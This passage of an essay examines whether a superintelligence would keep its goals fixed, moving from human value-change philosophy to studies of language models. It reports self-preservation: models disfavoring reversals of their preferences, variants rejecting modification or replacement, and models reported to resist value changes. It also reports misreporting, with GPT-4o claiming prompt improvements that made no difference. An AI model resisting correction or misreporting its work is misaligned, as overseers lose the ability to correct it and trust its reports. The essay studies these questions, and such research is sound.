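where α runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who assumes that her tastes will stay exactly as they are. Suppose that a hungry shopper values a cake at 8, and that tomorrow, after lunch, it will be worth only 2 to her. If α is 0.5, she predicts 5. She will buy the cake at a price she would not pay tomorrow.

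The shopper is wrong about what she will want tomorrow, whereas the agent in Bostrom's argument judges tomorrow by what it wants today. The ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues makes an extreme version of the shopper's mistake. The woman who signs a trust before the angel's visit also judges the future by today's wishes, but she does not mispredict what she will want.

The evidence on what people will do is thinner. In the last of the 2013 studies, Quoidbach and colleagues asked some of 170 adults what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years. They answered $129 on average. Others, asked what they would pay to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week, answered $80 on average. This suggests that people pay too much for future chances to enjoy what they like now. But nobody bought a ticket, so the study compares only hypothetical choices.

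A forecast can also influence what it predicts. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* cites evidence that people's ideas of their past and possible selves predict how well they later perform. A student who expects to become studious may work harder because of that expectation. Similarly, if a system published a forecast of its own conduct, people or its successor might act on the forecast.

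### Reluctance to change one's character

People are often unwilling to change themselves, and this can look like goal preservation. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found that healthy young people were much less willing to take a drug to improve a trait they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than to improve one they saw as less fundamental, such as memory.

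Goal preservation doesn't fully account for this reluctance to improve fundamental traits, and explains it poorly. A drug that made a shy man comfortable in company would help him make the friends he already wants. By Bostrom's reasoning he should take it, just as a system that wants people to flourish should accept a faster processor. The researchers also found that the reluctance went away when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be who they are. The slogan doesn't change what the drug does, so it shouldn't matter to someone who objects only to the effects.

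Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* asks whether you would change all your tastes overnight with a snap of your fingers, if you would wake up able to cook the new food you liked and with friends who liked it too. The writer would refuse, but finds it hard to explain why. The fact that your tastes are your own, or part of your core self, is no obvious reason to keep them. Yet few people would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake, since most who drink the juice do it for their health.

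Some of people's reluctance to change their values may protect things they care about. A woman who cares about her husband as well as her own pleasure might not want new tastes that could make her lose interest in him. The rest of the reluctance seems to be attachment to who they are now. A machine would have that attachment only if its makers built it in or it learned it from people, so human reluctance is weak evidence that a superintelligence would refuse to change its goals.

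### Choosing for a self with other values

Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to consent, because he believes that by then he will no longer be the man she made the promise to.

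The nobleman has avoided the end of history illusion. He foresees that his values may change and lead him to keep the land, and he acts to prevent that. But he can't foresee why they might change. He may come to enjoy being rich. Or he may learn that peasants who get land without tools or credit soon lose it to moneylenders, and want to give it to them in a better way. The second change passes the test for a refinement rather than a replacement, because his younger self would approve of it, but the document blocks both changes.

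Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices that remake the chooser "big decisions". By her definition, they change a person's central beliefs and desires, they are hard to reverse, and the person knows this when choosing. Marriage, emigration and having a child can all be examples. Because such a decision changes the person's values, it is unclear whether the old values or the new ones should settle it. She also noticed that people often avoid big decisions by drifting. A couple may take a one-year job abroad, extend it, buy a house and raise their children there without ever deciding to emigrate. A machine's goal could similarly change through a series of small steps, without the machine ever deciding to change it.

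L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where the chooser can't know beforehand what the result will be like. One of her examples is the chance to become a vampire. Vampires say it is wonderful, but they judge it by the tastes they gained by becoming vampires. She thinks having a first child can be similar, because it gives parents an experience they couldn't have imagined and changes what they care about. Paul argues that if someone can't know what an outcome will be like for her, she can't give it a utility by imagining it, so the usual method of choosing fails. She suggests that people can still choose such an experience to find out who they will become.

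A common reply, a version of which Richard Pettigrew has defended, is that not knowing a utility is just one more kind of uncertainty. Suppose surveys showed that 70 per cent of people like a certain woman ended up valuing parenthood at 20 on her scale, and 30 per cent at −10. She could then calculate its expected utility as 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11 without having to imagine being a parent. This is a good answer to the difficulty about imagination, but not to the vampire problem, because the parents in the survey have already changed, and she may not accept their judgement of what their lives are worth.

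Pettigrew takes up that second difficulty in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves into a weighted average. Leave past selves aside for the nobleman, and suppose his younger self scores giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, while the older self he expects to become scores them at 2 and 8. If the older self gets a weight of w, then:

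- Give the land away: 10 × (1 − w) + 2w = 10 − 8w
- Keep the land: 0 × (1 − w) + 8w = 8w

He should give it away if w is below 0.625. Bostrom's argument in effect sets w at zero. Justifying a positive w requires a common scale for the two men's scores, and finding one is the same problem as comparing megajoules with paperclips. It also requires a reason for the younger man to count the older man's wishes at all. A person may have such a reason, because his future self will be able to suffer. A superintelligence that wants only human flourishing would have one only if its successor's satisfaction mattered to that goal.

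In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who change their values on purpose. One example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. At first she mostly hears noise, and she may need a treat to stay awake at a concert. Her current values can't fully justify the effort, because she doesn't yet see what is good about the music. But she has a dim idea of its value and is trying to grasp it better, and Callard thinks such incomplete reasons can be good ones.

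If Callard is right, an agent can work towards new values rationally without first proving that they will serve its old ones. The objection that the student already had the goal of appreciating whatever is worth appreciating has the same fault as the claim that Totschnig's machine must have wanted justified goals all along. Whether an agent can aspire to new values seems to depend on how it regards its present ones. A system can do so, as the student does, if it treats its picture of flourishing as a poor first sketch, but not if its goal is a finished formula.

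### Where a superintelligence would differ

Bostrom thought that people may have no top goal, which makes changes in their values hard to foresee. A man who cares about his work, his family and his comfort can change how much each matters to him over many years without ever deciding to. A machine with an explicit utility function could compare its old function with its new one on any outcome it can describe. It could also store its old judgements and apply them again to the same cases, without relying on memory or introducing random error. It would never believe that it cared less about status than before when it actually cared more. If its motives were as muddled as a person's, though, keeping exact records would not make them clearer.

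Students may expect to improve because they like to think well of themselves. A superintelligence would not need to share this vanity, and could forecast its own decline calmly. But if it had searched through thousands of goals for a better one, it would still tend to overrate the goal it picked, because the highest of many uncertain estimates is usually too high. This is known as the optimizer's curse.

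Before changing its goals, a machine could run many copies of its proposed successor and watch them, which no person has been able to do before a big decision such as becoming a parent. If a successor would harm people in one run out of every thousand, the chance that 3,000 independent runs would all show no harm is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The runs would not be independent, however, because the same system would have to simulate the world in all of them. Anything it left out, such as how people would behave after fifty years without having to work, would be missing from every run.

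Some human difficulties would also be worse for the machine. A woman who wonders whether to have a child can ask a sister who has children, or read about millions of parents who made the same choice. The first superintelligence to consider a new goal would have no earlier superintelligence to learn from. It could study weaker machines and people who had changed their values, but it would have to judge for itself how closely they resembled it. More intelligence would help with that judgement, but the machine would still lack examples of its own kind.

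A machine's values could also change more than a person's. The British students in Guo and Spina remembered moving by 1.61 points per value in ten years, on a scale from −1 to 7, and many of them had grown up in that time. An edit could move a machine's rating of a value from one end of such a scale to the other between two steps of a calculation. People who change slowly keep most of their old concerns while they discover what the new ones are like, and can turn back, but a machine that changed all its values at once might have no reason left to reverse the change.

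Intelligence wouldn't settle how much weight the successor's values deserve, either. Even if the nobleman could forecast exactly how he will feel about his estates at fifty, he still wouldn't know whether w should be zero or one half. Similarly, more computing power may reduce cluelessness about the distant future by narrowing the range of plausible forecasts, but it can't determine which rule to use for acting on the range that remains.

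When people's values change, others may also hold them back. Friends object, employers complain, and a spouse may refuse consent. A superintelligence without rivals would have no such check unless it arranged one. While it still wanted people to flourish, it could, for example, give a group of people or an unedited copy of itself the power to veto a change. Whoever held the veto would be in the position of the nobleman's wife. When her husband asks for the land back at fifty, she has to work out whether he has grown greedy or has learned something about peasants and moneylenders, and a superintelligence could argue for its new goal far better than he can.

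## What current AI systems show

Bostrom's argument concerns a system with a clearly identified top goal. The most capable AI systems that researchers can study today are language models such as Claude and GPT, and nobody writes a top goal into them. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives the kind of answers its developers want. Developers and users then give it particular goals in plain words, often in a system prompt, which the model reads before each conversation. So the hospital system's goal file has two rough counterparts, the prompt and the weights. Anyone with access can edit the goal in the prompt in seconds, but whether the model acts on that goal depends on the weights, which nobody can read like a file.

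### Whether such a system would have a fixed goal

Some people doubt that advanced AI will have fixed goals. Humans are the only known general intelligences, and their goals shift. Developers also train language models to take up a new goal with every request, such as debugging a program or translating a poem. A defender of Bostrom could answer that these are only means to one unchanging goal, which is to follow instructions. But several different goals would produce the same behaviour in training, such as doing what the user asks, winning the user's approval, or producing work that looks finished. The behaviour alone doesn't show which of these goals a model has, or whether it has any of them in Bostrom's sense.

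Others expect models to settle on definite goals by thinking about them. An agent that runs a long project has to keep checking what each subtask is for, and the same habit could lead it to examine the purpose of the project itself. If it can remember its conclusions, they may shape everything it does later. Once it finds that its goals compete for the same time and money, it has a reason to rank them and to stop its later versions from changing the ranking. Bostrom's argument would then apply to whatever goals the agent had settled on, even if its developers intended none of them.

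A sceptic might compare following instructions to thirst. People can reflect on why they get thirsty, and even wish they didn't, but this doesn't make them less thirsty. Training may have fixed instruction-following just as firmly in a language model. But hunger strikers refuse to eat despite their hunger, because of a conclusion they reached by thinking.

Developers can make such reflection more or less likely. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a statement of the values it wants the model to have. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules. It leaves open what Anthropic's more specific guidelines require, because Anthropic expects those to change.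 A model that treats these guidelines as guidance can accept new ones without changing its top-level goal, whereas a model that took one year's guidelines as that goal would have Bostrom's reason to resist the next year's. But leaving more to the model's judgement also gives it more room to refine its values into something Anthropic would reject.

### How consistent the models' preferences are

An agent can't have a utility function unless its preferences are reasonably consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that this formula would match the model's choices as closely as possible:

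P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a gap in standard deviations into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cyclic preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did.

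The fitted utilities matched the models' answers less closely when the models answered freely. When asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, for example, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. Models could also give conflicting answers depending on how they were asked. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny this preference if asked directly.

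*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found less consistency in a different test. It gave eight models six kinds of trade-off between scoring points and other objectives, and varied the intensity of each scenario. Intensity had a statistically significant link with the model's choices in only 23 of the 48 combinations of model and trade-off. The model switched its choice within the tested range in only 15 of those. A model can therefore rank hundreds of sentences consistently and still have no stable rate at which it would trade one thing for another.

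Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models regard changes to their own preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes was reversed, and had the model compare those futures with other outcomes. Some of the reversed preferences were strong and others slight. The larger the model, the more strongly it disfavored reversals of strong preferences compared with reversals of slight ones. Bostrom's argument predicts this pattern, since reversing a stronger preference would lead to worse outcomes by the model's present preferences. But a model could also have picked up the pattern from human writing, in which people often dread becoming someone with opposite values. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result does not show present models actively resisting such changes.

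Developers can shift these attitudes without changing the model's other goals. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes 30 variants of language models trained on different descriptions of what the model is. The descriptions changed what the models said about modification, replacement, copying and the design of their successors. Some variants rejected changes to whatever they had learned to regard as themselves more often than the original models did. The models made all these choices in imaginary, one-step scenarios. Such a model may object to a change because of what it has learned to regard as itself, even if it hasn't predicted what the change would do.

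### Whether the preferences affect what models do

If a model wanted an outcome, one would expect it to work harder when good work might bring that outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another, and fitted a utility function that predicted about 94 per cent of its other choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. They promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing this promise.

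Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models were not already writing as well as they could. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, but that would not easily explain why they wrote worse for a harmful one. The researchers had picked causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so habits from training seem to have affected the writing where the fitted preferences did not.

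This experiment covers only the quality of written work, and a preference might show up in other ways, such as which files an agent deletes. Still, it is a reason for caution about the result on reversed preferences. A system could consistently rate a change to its goals as bad and do nothing to prevent it, or say that it welcomed correction and then work against it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening in a system to test whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores the goal and keeps it stable.

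### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured models' actions directly. They had four models from 2024 each manage a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt that set a goal such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each model then came under pressure to pursue the opposite goal, through emails and news stories that never ordered it to switch. The drift score was how much less of its budget, as a share of the total, the model invested in line with its original goal under this pressure. A model that invested 80 per cent that way without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2.

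When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal".

In a harder version, the model was told to make money first, as a means, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the models drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. When the emails also contained pressure to make a profit, it usually named a goal close to profit when asked at the end what it was pursuing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, but after the longest first phases it sometimes failed to sell a few stocks it no longer had a reason to hold.

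Arike and colleagues think the models drifted mainly because they copied the pattern of their own earlier actions. Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance from the original instruction could not explain much of it. This was goal drift in the strict sense, because GPT-4o mini had not weighed one goal against another and chosen profit.

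A year later, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted and had them take over from it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully return to it. In the hardest version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

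The fund's stated goal had never changed. A superintelligence would presumably be better than GPT-4o mini at keeping its goal in mind, and the progress between the two studies supports this. But any successor that learns its job from its predecessor's records could inherit the predecessor's mistakes, even if their goal files are identical.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version that reasons before it acts usually switched. The standard version may have kept pursuing profit because it didn't notice the new instruction, not because it was protecting its goal. That explanation would fit with the copying that Arike and colleagues found.

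All these goals came from prompts. Arike and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who report that language models have sometimes acted to prevent changes to values they acquired in training, without being prompted to.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models edit their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, test it in conversations, and either adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. In a third of the 54 runs the model could do whatever it liked, in another third its task was to make itself better, and in the rest it was to make itself happier.

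The models differed mainly in whether they stopped. In the runs aimed at making the model better, Stroganov also checked a sample of the changes by having a model running on its old prompt compare two answers to the same question, one written under the old prompt and one under the new. The model didn't know which was which. This applies the predecessor's standard to its successor, as Bostrom's argument requires.

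| Model | Runs in which it stopped | Drafts it rejected | New better / old better / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

GPT-4o rewrote its prompt about a hundred times in one run, reporting improvements that made no detectable difference to its answers. GPT-5.1's changes made it worse more often than better by its own earlier standard. None of the models allowed for the possibility that a single test conversation might mislead by chance. A system that ignored chance error in its forecasts of new goals would tend to choose goals it had overestimated, a bias known as the optimizer's curse.

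The values in the prompts were more stable than the wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models, even after a hundred or so rewrites. But Stroganov measured what the prompts said, not how the models behaved under them. The weights also stayed the same, so the same trained model wrote and judged every version. The experiment provides little evidence about a system that can edit whatever makes it prefer one set of values to another.

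In 8 of the 18 runs aimed at happiness, however, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user and was only about the model's own state. The instruction had asked for something like this, so the models didn't drop the user on their own initiative. Still, a system told to improve some aspect of itself could neglect the people it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky had a similar concern in 2001, when he warned against making self-improvement a separate goal.

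Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave values to agents that improve a program over 15 sessions. One set of values, called openness, favoured bold changes, and another, called conservation, favoured cautious ones. On a programming-contest problem, all ten runs with openness beat all ten with conservation. The researchers restored the original values before every session to prevent drift. When the agents could revise their values instead, the differences in performance narrowed, and the agents that started with the best-performing values did worse than when those values were fixed. The values were a means of writing good programs, and some of the revisions seem to have been mistakes by that standard.

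Agents that rewrite their own code now usually rely on tests. Liang and colleagues contrast Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses task performance to guide its rewrites. Tests let a system improve without a proof, but they are noisy. Suppose an old and a new version each have an even chance of solving any task, and each attempts 100 tasks. The new version will score higher about 47 per cent of the time, although it is no better. More tasks would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't reveal a loss of something the tests don't measure. If the hospital system tested each new version only on how many patients it cured, it could adopt one that had stopped asking patients for consent.
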